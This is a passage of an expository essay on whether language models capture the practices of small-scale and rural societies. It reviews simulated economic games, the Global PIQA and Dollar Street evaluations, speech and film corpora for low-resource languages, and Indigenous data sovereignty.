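González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025), in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, had a language model play these games as a member of a small-scale society. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) The societies were the Machiguenga, the Orma, the Hadza of Tanzania, the Tsimané of Bolivia, the Aché of Paraguay and the Yanomami of Venezuela and Brazil.

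For each society, a program searched Google for what characterises the tribe and picked out the most relevant passages from the top results. A language model turned these into a profile covering topics such as kinship, economy and values. The researchers then gave the profile to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model already old by 2025, and told it to answer as a representative member of the tribe. They asked it to say yes or no to every split from 0 to 100 per cent, in steps of ten, and repeated each question 100 times.

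The table covers the five societies with field results. The simulated averages weight each offer by how often the simulated player agreed to make it. "Low" means up to 20 per cent for the real players and 10 to 30 per cent for the simulated ones.

| Society | Real average offer | Estimate from the formula | Simulated average offer | Low offers real players rejected | Low offers simulated players rejected |
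|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga | 26% | 34% | 57% | 1 of 10 | 54% |
| Hadza | 33% | 36% | 55% | 9 of 21 | 77% |
| Tsimané | 37% | 32% | 56% | 0 of 5 | 68% |
| Orma | 44% | 41% | 58% | none made | 72% |
| Aché | 48% | 45% | 55% | 0 of 2 | 73% |

González Bonorino and colleagues conclude that their simulated players resemble real ones qualitatively. The responders' results give this some support, since the simulated Hadza refused low offers more often than the other four groups, as the real Hadza did. But the simulated players refused far too often overall. Nearly half the offers made by real Tsimané were for 30 per cent of the sum or less, and responders accepted every one. The simulated Tsimané turned down even the entire sum in 44 of 100 trials.

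The researchers suggest that the profiles may reflect recent contact with markets, which would make people less willing to accept a small share. That could explain some refusals of low offers, but it hardly explains refusing every offer. The Au and Gnau do refuse very generous offers, but no Tsimané responder in the field refused any offer.

The results for proposers give even less support. Real offers in these five societies ranged from 26 to 48 per cent, while the simulated averages were all within about four percentage points of one another. The simulated Machiguenga agreed to give away 60 per cent in 75 of 100 trials, more often than any other simulated society, although the real Machiguenga made the lowest offers of the five. Given two numbers per society, the formula does much better, but partly because the researchers fitted it to these same societies.

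Statistical tests found highly significant differences between the simulated societies, but such tests can pick up differences in how readily a simulated player says yes to anything. The Machiguenga player agreed to 330 of 1,100 proposed offers and the Yanomami player to 73. We can't infer from these counts which of them would give more. Asking the model to name one amount, as a real proposer must, would have made the comparison much clearer.

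The yes-or-no format caused more trouble in the dictator game, in which the other player has to take whatever the first one gives. No simulated society agreed to more than 46 of its 1,100 proposals, so the answers hardly indicate what any of them would have given. The claim that the simulated Machiguenga and Tsimané were more selfish than the Aché rests largely on how often each agreed to give nothing, which was 20 times in 100 for the Machiguenga, 21 for the Tsimané and 3 for the Aché. In the 2001 field results, however, every Tsimané player gave something.

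In one published answer, the simulated Hadza responder refused 6 dollars out of 10 on the grounds that taking more than the proposer would violate Hadza equality. Fieldworkers report that many Hadza hunters try to avoid sharing meat and give it up because they fear gossip and exclusion. A web page can correctly call the Hadza egalitarian, but the model seems to have gone wrong by treating this thin description as each person's motive. The profile also had to represent all Hadza, though offers averaged 40 per cent in the largest camp and 27 per cent in the smaller ones.

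### Recall, inference and a supplied profile

Even a close match would have been hard to interpret, because the field results have been online for years. The model's training data might have included the fact that the Machiguenga offer about a quarter, or the search for a profile might have found a page that mentions it. This is less of a worry here because the poor match suggests that GPT-3.5 didn't use the Machiguenga result, even if it had learned it. Newer models may have memorized more, so a better score from one of them would need to be checked for this problem.

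Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, checked this by giving twelve fairly small models familiar games with altered rewards. In the altered ultimatum game, players divided 100 points, but a responder who refused an offer still received 40. A responder playing for points should therefore refuse any offer below 40 and accept any offer above it. Only one model, the one trained to reason, set its limit correctly. Another adopted a limit only after the rewards changed, but set it where people usually do in the ordinary game. None of the tests involved small-scale societies, and a model can fail them because it reasons poorly as well as because it relies on its memory of the ordinary game.

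Another problem is that the researchers supplied the profiles, so the experiment measured how GPT-3.5 used them, much as the ritual-coding study measured how models read ethnographers' accounts. This makes it weak evidence about what the model had learned in training. González Bonorino and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders wrote most of their sources, which included Wikipedia and *National Geographic*, and suggest using songs and stories from the societies themselves. They also had a model write profiles from memory, but found these unreliable.

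They recommend simulating a society before anyone has played the games there, then doing the fieldwork, so that the model could not recall the results. A cheaper step would be to describe the livelihoods of the 15 societies without names or places and ask a current model to predict the average offer in each. If the model did no better than the formula, it would have added little to the two rankings the formula uses. If it also predicted the difference between the Achuar and the Quichua, it would have either used information in the descriptions that the rankings miss or recognised the villages.

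### Everyday know-how in 141 language varieties

The games are about what people owe one another. *Global PIQA* (2025) tests practical knowledge, such as how people use everyday objects and prepare food. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote it, mostly by hand and in languages they speak. One question might be whether to soften a banana leaf over the fire before or after wrapping food in it.

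The benchmark has two parts. For the local part, speakers of 136 language varieties wrote new questions, and the final version has 100 per variety, each with two possible answers. About 60 per cent of these questions involve something culturally specific, such as a dish, a festival or a local rule. For the translated part, two English speakers wrote 109 questions with as little local content as possible, and the team translated them into 131 varieties. It then dropped six that proved ambiguous, leaving 103, each with four possible answers.

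Comparing scores on the translated and local questions helps separate language skill from local knowledge. A model that does badly on the translated questions probably doesn't understand the language well. If it does well on those but badly on the local ones, it is more likely to lack local knowledge.

The latest results include GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all from 2026, though developers have since released stronger models. Some commercial systems averaged above 90 per cent on both parts. The table shows the best score by any model in six of the weakest languages. Guessing earns 25 per cent on the translated part and 50 per cent on the local part, so the table also shows how much of the gap between guessing and a perfect score the best model closed. On Lingala's local questions, the best model scored 72 per cent, which closed (72 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50) = 44 per cent of the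 gap.

| Language | Translated questions | Local questions | Translated, allowing for guessing | Local, allowing for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ekpeye | 33% | 65% | 11% | 30% |
| Idoma | 37% | 75% | 16% | 50% |
| Isoko | 60% | 96% | 47% | 92% |
| Urhobo | 66% | 89% | 55% | 78% |
| Lingala | 92% | 72% | 89% | 44% |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95% | 76% | 93% | 52% |

In tests in Ekpeye and Idoma, two languages of Nigeria, the main obstacle is the language itself. The best score among many models in Ekpeye was 33 per cent, which a program that guessed would reach about one time in twenty, so the models may hardly understand the language. Their low scores on the local questions therefore don't show what they know about Ekpeye life.

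By contrast, the best models understand Lingala, spoken in the two Congos, and Plateau Malagasy well but do much worse on local questions in both languages, and the drop is larger after allowing for guessing. With 100 questions, though, a score of 72 is compatible with a true level anywhere from about 63 to 81. The local questions also vary in difficulty between languages, as *Global PIQA* warns. In Isoko, for example, models that answered only 60 per cent of the translated questions correctly reached 96 per cent on the local ones, probably because the local questions were easy or the wrong answers were obvious.

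Some languages have scores only for the local part. The best model reached 79 per cent in Zarma, 70 per cent in Sundanese, 63 per cent in Meitei and 59 per cent in Burushaski. Sundanese has tens of millions of speakers, so poor results aren't confined to tiny communities.

Even the translated questions were not entirely neutral. The team dropped six questions, including one that depended on the difference between melting and dissolving sugar. At least 25 of the language varieties use the same verb for both. Ekpeye has no words for north, south, east or west, so the team could not use two more questions in that language.

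The local part of the test is much closer to practice than a survey of values is. One group spent a month adapting sentences its members had heard from family and friends, and another read its questions to parents and grandparents. Still, most of the authors were language-technology researchers, and 29 of the 146 groups took ideas from sources such as recipe blogs and repair pages, which a model may also have learned from.

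The instructions also called for questions that an average native speaker could probably answer. This rule is sensible for a test of common knowledge, but it excludes whatever only herders or fishers know. A Malagasy speaker who works in an office should be able to answer the questions as well as one who grows rice. A high score is therefore evidence of shared everyday knowledge, but little evidence that a model could advise either of them on growing rice.

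### Household objects at different incomes

Photographs can also reveal when a system expects people to own things they don't have. Dollar Street contains 38,479 photographs of objects and activities, such as toothbrushes, stoves and fetching water, from homes in 63 countries. Each photograph comes with an estimate of the household's monthly income, which ranges from about $27 to $19,671 after adjustment for local prices.

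*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019) used the collection to test six programs that name the object in a picture. Accuracy was about 10 per cent lower for homes with less than 50 dollars a month than for those with more than 3,500 dollars. Some objects, such as dish soap, looked different. Others were in unexpected places, such as a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom, and the programs had presumably learned to associate toothbrushes with sinks. These programs are long out of date, so the size of the gap is no guide to current systems, but a language model could reproduce the same kind of association in words.

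A photograph may also be hard to recognise for reasons unrelated to income, such as poor framing. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) addresses this by having people compare about 14,000 of the images with three typical pictures of the same object. They noted differences such as pose, size and style, and whether something blocked the view. A program that fails because a pot hides half the stove needs different training from one that fails because its training images included no stoves made of three stones.

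Later studies used the collection to test models that handle both pictures and text. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023) compares their performance across incomes, and *Uplifting Lower-Income Data* (2024) tests prompts that are in another language or mention the country or income. If mentioning a low income helps a model recognise a stove, the model has learned what stoves in poorer homes look like but defaults to those in richer homes when the prompt doesn't mention income.

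All these studies mainly measure assumptions about resources and don't measure practice. A model can recognise a three-stone stove without being able to explain how to keep it burning in the rain. Income is also a rough guide to livelihood, since a street trader and a herder may both live on 50 dollars a month but own almost none of the same things.

*Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) comes closer to practice by relabelling the photographs according to what people use the objects for. A plastic toothbrush and a chewed twig would both fall under a label such as "cleaning teeth". However, GPT-4o wrote the descriptions of use, and 21 people in seven countries checked them. They mostly agreed that the descriptions fitted, but three people per country can't represent every household. A description that fits a photograph may also omit an object's other uses, for example that a cooking pot is also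 the family's only bucket.

### Milk without a refrigerator

Suppose a herder has ten litres more milk than her family needs, and market day is three days away. She asks a chatbot how to keep the milk until then. It tells her to cool the milk to 4°C within two hours and store it in a steel can scrubbed with detergent and rinsed under running water, and to buy a can if she doesn't have one.

This is good advice for a dairy, but she has no refrigerator, carries her water from a well an hour away, and will have no cash until she sells the milk.

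A trader sells ice, so the milk can be cooled. Suppose she has 10 litres, fresh milk sells for 10 shillings a litre, and enough ice for three days costs 30 shillings. She would earn 100 shillings and have 70 left after paying for the ice. If she lets the milk sour instead, it will keep without ice but sell for only 6 shillings a litre, or 60 in all. An adviser who compared the profits would recommend the ice, but she can't buy it because she needs the 30 shillings today and won't earn the 100 for three days.

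The trader may let her pay later. If he charges less than 10 shillings for the delay, ice is still the better choice. If he charges 15, ice would leave her with 55 shillings, and she should sour the milk instead. The best advice therefore depends on what he charges, which is unlikely to be in any training corpus.

Souring also solves part of the water problem if her family uses gourds. Many East African herders clean the inside of a milk gourd with smouldering wood, which takes far less water than scrubbing a can. She may also be better off giving some milk to a neighbour whose cows are dry, if the neighbour will do the same for her next year. That choice depends on the kind of sharing the economic games tried to measure.

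The model may still contain information about sour milk and gourds, despite the chatbot's answer. Researchers could check by repeating the question and adding that she has no refrigerator, piped water or cash. If the chatbot then suggested souring the milk, the model would have the relevant information, but its first answer fitted a different kind of household. If it suggested a cheaper refrigerator, a wrong assumption about the household would not fully explain the failure.

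### The work that these tests leave out

None of the tests described here evaluates a model's advice on how people make a living. The field games included foragers, gardeners, herders, farmers and whale hunters, but recorded only how they divided or contributed money. The simulated players included no settled farming or fishing community. Global PIQA excludes specialist knowledge by design, and Dollar Street shows what is in people's homes, so neither tests the decisions people make while farming or fishing.

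The tests covered here therefore leave out the main decisions in most rural livelihoods, such as when a herder should move or sell animals, which seed a smallholder should plant after a failed rain, where a fisher should set nets, and which wild foods a forager can safely take. The chatbot that advises more than 8 million farmers would be a good place to start, because farmers already ask it real questions.

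A fair test would need local practitioners to mark each answer separately on whether it is true, whether the household could act on it, and how it compares with what experienced people there would do. A single mark would not distinguish a false answer from a true one the household could not use. The markers should also be free to prefer a new method to the local one, since local practice may be wrong and a farmer may be asking because the usual method has failed.

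The test should also let the model ask questions. An experienced herder who heard about the ten litres of milk would probably ask how far away the market is and whether anyone nearby sells ice. Most benchmarks require an immediate answer, so a model that asked the same questions would get no marks.

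## Recording more of practice, and the case against recording it

A herder who knows how to keep ten litres of milk without ice could record an explanation on a phone in a few minutes, even if she can't write. If enough people like her did so, developers could train models on practices that nobody has written about. As with added text, supporters of the coverage view would expect the recordings to improve the models' judgement, even if developers used only plain transcripts. Supporters of the in-principle view would expect the models only to describe the practices better.

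The in-principle view, however, has different implications for sound and film depending on which argument supports it. Ong argued that writing detaches words from the situation in which they are spoken. If that is the problem, a recording might keep some of what a page loses. Ryle's argument suggests instead that the problem is never having done the work, in which case a thousand hours of filmed milking would help a model little more than a book about milking.

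### From an elder's voice to a model's answer

Suppose an elderly sandalwood grower in Karnataka talks to a volunteer from a village radio station. Sandalwood trees take some of their water and nutrients from the roots of neighbouring plants, so growers have to choose those plants carefully. The man points to two shrubs and says, in local Kannada, "Not this one. That one, but only once it has settled." His advice goes through several steps before a model can use it, and part of it can be lost at each step.

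| Step | What happens to the advice | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | A microphone picks up his voice | Which shrubs he pointed to, the slope and soil, and the neighbours who nodded or laughed |
| Speech recognition | A program turns the sound into text | Pauses, tone of voice, and dialect words that the program doesn't know |
| Editing | Somebody puts the text into standard written Kannada | Local forms that show where he comes from |
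| Translation | A person or program puts it into English | The shrub's local name, and any sense of "settled" that the translator didn't choose |
| Training or retrieval | A model learns from the text or looks it up | His name, and whether he had the right to pass the advice on |

The volunteer could prevent some of these losses by photographing the shrubs and noting who was there, but this takes time, and she has to know what will matter.

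Emphasis is one of the smaller losses, and researchers have measured it. If a woman says "My brother tells that story" and stresses "brother", she may mean that she isn't entitled to tell it herself, but the transcript doesn't show the stress. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) compares models given text with models given the recording. On the words where every text model made the same mistake about emphasis, a speech model was right 58.9 per cent of the time. Two people who read the same text aloud matched each other's emphasis on only 64.2 per cent of the words, so no model could have predicted both readings from the text. The speech models matched the reader in the recording they were given on about 80 per cent of the words and the other reader on about 66 per cent, though the sample was small.

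The last step in the table can take two forms. In one, a developer trains a model on the transcripts along with all its other training data, so the transcripts may have little effect. Diarra, Coulibaly and colleagues (2025), in *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP*, describe collecting 612 hours of spontaneous speech in Bambara, a West African language. At about 150 words a minute, that comes to 5.5 million words, or perhaps 10 million tokens. This would be one millionth of a training corpus of 10 trillion tokens, unless the developer gave it extra weight.

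With retrieval, the transcripts stay in a separate archive. When somebody asks a question, a program searches the archive and gives the model the most relevant passages to answer from. A single recording can then determine the answer, however small its share of the world's text. The people who run the archive can also name the speaker, correct a mistake or remove the recording, all of which are hard to do once a model has been trained on it.

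Madva, Srivatsa and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation*, propose a design of this kind. They want to collect unscripted speech from sources such as community radio, turn it into searchable text and connect it to language models. They describe two applications that use recordings from rural Karnataka. The first, Graama Kannada, searches the recordings of a village radio organisation. The search accepts approximate matches because transcripts of noisy village speech contain many errors. That should help with misspelt words but not with different words for the same thing, such as *duddu* in Bengaluru and *rokka* in Dharwad, which both mean money.

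The second application, Parichaya, holds recordings about growing sandalwood. Users can browse frequent words in context, or ask a question and get an answer with the audio clip it came from. Someone who doubted the advice about the shrubs could listen to the man and hear whether he hesitated. Madva and colleagues do not describe any test of whether growers get better advice this way than from a model without the archive.

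### Better transcripts and better knowledge

Speech recognition for poorly served languages can improve quickly with training. In *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026), Whisper large-v3, a widely used OpenAI recogniser, got 50.3 per cent of characters wrong at first. Specifying the language reduced the error rate only to 45.1 per cent, but further training reduced it to 13.5 per cent.

Adjovi, Olufemi and colleagues (2026), in *From Speech to Text Corpora*, tried to use speech to build a text corpus for Fongbe, which about 2.2 million people speak, mainly in Benin. They had 12.3 hours of transcribed recordings and used fewer than six of them to train an existing speech recogniser. On people reading aloud, its word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words in the correct transcript) fell from 23.7 to 9.48 per cent. If errors were spread at random, about six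 in seven 20-word sentences would still contain at least one.

YouTube videos were much harder to transcribe. Native speakers rated 50 transcribed segments from 0 to 100 and gave the Fongbe transcripts an average of 36.5. Hausa transcripts, from a different recogniser, averaged 57.4. The Fongbe recogniser often got tone marks wrong, which can change one word into another. Yet its average confidence score was 0.84, compared with 0.73 for the Hausa recogniser, so selecting transcripts by confidence would keep many bad ones.

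Transcripts of lessons and news were also better than those of music and cultural programmes, although Adjovi and colleagues did not measure each kind of video separately. If this holds generally, selecting the best transcripts would produce a corpus with many language lessons and few songs. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) cites a related finding that seven speech recognisers for Akan, a language of Ghana, lost accuracy when the kind of speech changed, for instance from scripture readings to conversations about money.

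Some collections are far larger. VAANI, which Madva and colleagues list, contains 2,043 hours of transcribed speech in 105 languages of India, an average of about 19 hours per language. But such projects mostly report results about transcription. *Whisper-Based Speech Transcription from Videos Across Multiple Languages for Cross-Cultural Understanding* (2026) shows that 30 to 200 hours of training data can improve transcripts substantially. It leaves to future work how the remaining errors affect the cultural information that researchers extract from the transcripts.

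*Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating a model's speech recognition from its cultural knowledge. Native speakers of 15 African languages wrote about 7,500 questions and answers about pictures of local life and read them aloud, so the researchers could ask the same question in writing or in speech. Without multiple-choice options, the smaller models, which anyone can download, correctly answered only 2 to 5 per cent of the spoken questions in African languages. Poor speech recognition explains much of this, as these models' word error rates ranged from 85 per cent to over 100 per cent, which is possible because extra words count as errors.

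Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, did about as well with speech as with text. Even with questions in written English, it answered 78 per cent correctly when given answer options but only 38 per cent without them. Better speech recognition would not have closed that gap. Speech lets people who can't write question a model, but the model still needs to have learned the answer.

A voice can also give a model a hint that the transcript lacks. In *MMA-ASIA* (2025), a Qwen model's accuracy was 2.8 per cent higher with an Indonesian accent and 3.6 per cent higher with a Japanese one than with standard English. The model had probably learned to associate each accent with its country, so hearing the accent may have helped it about as much as reading the country's name would have.

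### What a camera adds

Film would have shown which shrubs the sandalwood grower meant. It might also have captured the Osaka baker's twist, which Tanaka noticed only after she had imitated him for a while. But viewers would also have seen hundreds of other movements, with no indication of which one mattered.

A viewer also can't feel what the person on screen feels, such as how firm a cow's flank is when a herder presses it. The herder may lose the cow by misjudging it, a risk the viewer doesn't share. Film of a teacher correcting a pupil would be valuable, but the corrections address the pupil's mistakes, not the viewer's.

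Current models also miss much of what film does show. In *MINERVA-Cultural*, Singh, Nagrani and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2025 2,400 questions about 540 videos from 18 places, including rituals, festivals and cooking. Local people answered 95 per cent correctly, while the best model managed 45 per cent overall and 28 per cent on videos in Telugu, a major language of southern India. Part of the gap comes from the study's design, because the researchers trained the question writers to find questions that models would get wrong and let the local people search the web. Even so, they traced 75 per cent of the models' failures to misperceiving cultural elements in the picture.

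A model may know about an object but fail to recognise it. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), scores dropped by about 8 to 28 points when models saw a cultural item instead of reading its name. *VideoNorms* (2025), which uses videos from the United States and China, found that models had more difficulty identifying non-verbal than verbal evidence that someone was following or breaking a norm. They seem to get least from the part of a video that a transcript leaves out. Models that generate video have a similar weakness. In *CultureScore* (2026), they reproduced cultural settings better than behaviour and relied heavily on place names in their instructions.

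Film also has gaps in coverage. MINERVA-Cultural's videos came from YouTube, where people are more likely to post footage of a festival than of someone clearing a drain. *CultureVidBench* (2026), a test for video generators, based its categories on how sources such as Wikipedia describe cultures, so it may overlook the same practices that written sources do.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested whether training a model on film or speech about local practice makes it more accurate about that practice. The closest evidence, from models trained on pictures as well as text, is discouraging.

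*GIMMICK* (Schneider, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 728 traditions from UNESCO's records of intangible heritage. When asked to describe a tradition given only its name, models that had learned from pictures did worse than text-only models from the same families. For traditions from Asia and the Pacific, the text-only Qwen2.5 scored 50.62 out of 100 and its counterpart with vision, Qwen2-VL, scored 40.02. Qwen2.5 appears from its name to be the newer model, which may explain part of the difference. The result is also weak evidence about training on film of a particular practice, because the developers had trained Qwen2-VL to handle pictures in general. In another task, leading commercial models answered 30 per cent of picture questions about food correctly, but only 8 per cent about rituals and 10 per cent about festivals.

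In *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), training models on cultural questions in text raised their scores on picture questions by 16.15 per cent on average, while training on picture questions raised scores on text questions by only 1.18 to 8.60 per cent, depending on the model. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) found that training on images as well as text helps models use their knowledge of categories, such as that a dog is an animal, but does not fundamentally change that knowledge. It did not study culture.

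These results fit the coverage view, since text accounted for most of the performance. But questions with short verbal answers favour text, and they are unlikely to show what a model can learn from film about handling a tool.

In a better experiment, researchers would film sandalwood growers at work, then train one copy of a model on transcripts, another on the audio and a third on the film. Growers would judge the three copies' advice about plots that none of the recordings covered. If the transcripts helped as much as the film, the coverage view would gain strong support. If only the film helped, text would be the obstacle, at least for this craft. If nothing helped, researchers would need to check whether human beginners learned anything from the same recordings before blaming the lack of practice.

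### Reasons to leave a practice unrecorded

The experiment assumes that the growers want a model to learn from them, but some communities have good reasons to refuse.

Some customs restrict who may learn something or when it may be told. A healer might teach a remedy only to an apprentice who has shown good judgement, and several Native American peoples tell certain stories only in winter. A chatbot that shares such knowledge with anyone at any time breaks these rules, even when its answer is accurate.

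Other knowledge belongs to a family or a place. Some Indigenous communities see their language as coming from the land or belonging to it, as Smart and colleagues point out, and communities may have their own understanding of who owns particular uses of it. A fluent speaker who agrees to a recording may be giving away something that isn't hers alone. Ownership can also protect a resource. A family that alone knows where a medicinal root grows can leave enough to grow back, but if people could learn the location from a chatbot, the root might be gone within a season.

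Finally, removing knowledge from its setting can change its meaning. When a grandmother tells a boy a story because he has lied, the story is a rebuke, but in an archive of folktales it becomes entertainment. A note could explain the occasion, but no reader would feel caught out as the boy did.

Only this last reason resembles the in-principle view. People who keep a remedy secret may refuse to have it written down because they believe text could convey it perfectly well. Their refusal also matters for how researchers score models, because a benchmark that counts ignorance of a closed ceremony as a failure rewards developers for obtaining what the community has chosen to withhold.

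### Who controls the record

Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous communities to govern how others collect, access and use data about their lands, cultures and knowledge. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance set out four principles for this in 2019, known by their initials as CARE:

- **Collective benefit:** communities should gain from the use of their data.
- **Authority to control:** communities decide who may use the data and how.
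- **Responsibility:** people who work with the data must answer to the community for what they do with it.
- **Ethics:** the community's rights and wellbeing come first throughout.

*IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026) describes two groups that act on such principles. Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station, rejected companies' offers to buy its recordings and wrote its own licence for its language data. The Algonquian Dictionaries Project bans unauthorised data mining, and in one case demanded the deletion of material that had been improperly copied into AI repositories. Deleting a file doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it, so refusal works best before training.

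IKTRACE is a system for finding out how academic literature presents Indigenous knowledge. Azin and colleagues developed its nine subject areas with Inuit partners in the Canadian Arctic, starting with a workshop about muskoxen in January 2024. The partners wanted control over how others write about them. They also wanted proper credit for people such as an elder who develops a new term in Inuinnaqtun, an endangered dialect. The system searched 417 public documents, about 31,000 pages, for relevant people, places and practices.

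The collection relies on existing literature to exclude sacred and undocumented knowledge. This excludes undocumented knowledge, but it excludes sacred knowledge only if no earlier researcher published any. That assumption is fairly safe for reports on wildlife genetics and food contamination, which make up much of the collection, but it would be unsafe for old ethnographies, which sometimes included what people had asked researchers to keep secret.

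Three academics who work closely with Indigenous communities reviewed 105 of the passages that one part of the system had found. They judged 82 of them useful to communities and 68 correctly categorised. Azin and colleagues plan to have community members check the results next, so these figures don't yet show what the communities think.

### Living with other people's defaults

Refusing to have practices recorded has a drawback, because people use chatbots whether or not the models have learned from their communities. In *Aligning AI with Culture*, published in Communications of the ACM, Fabro Steibel, who directs a technology institute in Rio de Janeiro, argues that people in Senegal are likely to receive answers shaped by the French language and colonial history.

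*Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Hawai'i. When someone asked ChatGPT about Captain James Cook's relationship with the islands, it answered that he was welcomed at first, but tensions grew and his visit "ended tragically" with his death. It didn't mention that Cook had tried to kidnap the ruling chief, Kalani'ōpu'u, or that his crew had brought diseases that killed thousands of Native Hawaiians.

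That is a serious omission in a classroom, but it gives communities little reason to record anything restricted. Historians have written about both the kidnapping and the diseases, so the model probably had the information and left it out. Where a missing record does cause harm, the knowledge is often ordinary, such as how to keep milk without ice, and most people would happily share it. The argument from absence is therefore stronger for this kind of knowledge than for restricted knowledge.

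Whether to record a practice is a harder question when the last person who can lead a ceremony is ill. The ceremony may be lost for good if nobody records her, but the community can't take it back once a model has learned it. Recording doesn't have to lead to training, though. The community can keep a closed archive for its grandchildren and let them decide who else may use it.

Azin and colleagues suggest that AI systems should defer to sources that a community has approved, and credit them. A teacher who asked about a chant might get an answer from the community's own archive, or learn that the subject is closed and whom to ask about it. In Zhao and colleagues' workshops, 22 public school educators on O'ahu wanted something similar. They wanted to see an answer's sources and trace the genealogy of the knowledge in them, which is an important part of Hawaiian cultural practice. A community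 could also run its own model. Masakhane, an African research network with more than 1,000 participants, has local communities manage research and development and makes data sovereignty a priority.

Azin and colleagues list deference as future work and have not tested it. A model that deferred would still contain whatever it had learned from outsiders' accounts, and might use them when the archive had no answer. Somebody would also have to decide who approves the sources. Communications of the ACM warns of disputes over who governs a model and what it should contain, and a young farmer may want the elders' planting advice online when the elders don't. Researchers could start testing deference on a subject that a community is willing to share. They could give a model access to an approved archive that contradicts better-known sources on some points, and count how often its answers follow the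 archive.
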